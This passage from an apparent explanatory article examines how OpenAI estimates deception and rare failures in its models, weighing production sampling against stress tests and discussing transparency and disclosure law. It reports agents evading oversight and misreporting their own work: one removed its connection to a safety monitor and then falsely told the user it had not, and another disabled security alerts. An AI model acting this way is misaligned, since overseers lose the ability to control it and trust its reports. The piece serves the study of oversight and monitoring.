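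OpenAI could run a similar study on deception by taking a random sample of flagged replies, matching each with an unflagged reply to a similar request, and comparing how often users objected, asked again or built on the answer. Estimating the harm to users would probably require asking them.

### Rare and serious failures

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a case. For a 95% chance, OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations, which would contain three cases on average. If the monitor wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000, it would raise about 300 false alarms alongside those three real cases. Yet a service with 100 million conversations would produce about ten such failures.

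Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only when an agent can change security settings, which is true of one conversation in 1,000. If one in 10,000 of those conversations contains the failure, a sample of 100,000 of them would include about ten cases. Dividing the group's failure rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer already knows where failures are likely, and it won't reveal a danger that arises from a new ability if old conversations never call for that ability.

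An average can hide incidents like one in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent was moving a program to a new version and removed its connection to a safety monitor, to match an example it was working from. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. A few days earlier, another agent had switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

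The false denial fits OpenAI's definition of deception because the agent misrepresented an action it had taken. It would count as one reply in a deception rate, the same as an unnecessary "Shall I go ahead?" If it had been the only deceptive reply among the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed for GPT-6 Astra, the rate would have been 0.002%. The other agent's action might not have counted, because nothing in the report suggests that it misled a user. Neither case would appear in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, since both agents were doing internal coding work.

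The incident shouldn't carry too much weight either. OpenAI did not consider the two cases among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), and the company thinks they may be examples of "benign" over-persistence, although it has no "satisfying explanation". A single case also can't show how often the behavior occurs, but it does provide a situation to test. OpenAI is now developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and such a test could put a model in the same position a thousand times.

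### Whether to trust figures that only the developer can check

Williams and colleagues want developers to use production data to estimate how often a model misbehaves, and to use stress tests to look for rare dangers. They argue that tests miss failures nobody thought of, exaggerate others and are easy for models to recognize, and that a random sample of real requests largely avoids these problems.

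The rate from real conversations gives every reply the same weight. That works for estimating how often deception occurs, but not how much harm it does, because one reply can matter more than thousands of others. Both methods can also miss a failure that seriously harms a few people if it is too rare to stand out in the sample and too ordinary for anyone to write a stress test about. The analyst's missing charts could be an example. OpenAI's sample also leaves out much of the business and coding traffic, where such failures are likely to do serious harm.

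Critics object that outsiders have to take production figures on trust. OpenAI chooses the sample, runs the monitor and decides what to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an outside list that grades incidents by severity, relies mostly on what companies have made public. It warns that companies could have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. Pat Ryan, a Democratic member of the US Congress, complained that OpenAI had refused to answer his and a colleague's questions about incidents similar to its models' hack of the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

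The law does little to settle this. In September 2026, Fortune found no US legislation that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Because this rule covers individual incidents, a developer could comply without publishing how often its model misleads people in ordinary use.

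OpenAI's researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly and reported that the main test of their method failed, a result that a company trying to look good would have been tempted to leave out. They acknowledge that only developers hold the best data, and they offer public conversations as a rough outside check. Registration stops researchers from changing their predictions after seeing the results, but it doesn't let anyone else inspect the conversations or the labels.

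By that standard, the missing-image rate is the most trustworthy figure OpenAI has published. The CharXiv questions are public, anyone can delete the charts, and counting attempted answers doesn't require the hidden chain of thought. An outsider with paid access to GPT-5.2 could repeat the test, though not necessarily with OpenAI's exact prompts and settings. But a developer can also train a model on a public test, and a figure that anyone can check may still describe a situation that few users encounter.

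The critics' objection is stronger against what OpenAI omits than against what it publishes. The company has published unfavorable results, including an 88.8% deception rate for its own new model and a deception rate in production for GPT-5.1 more than three times its predecessor's. But its system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol omit the overall production rate.
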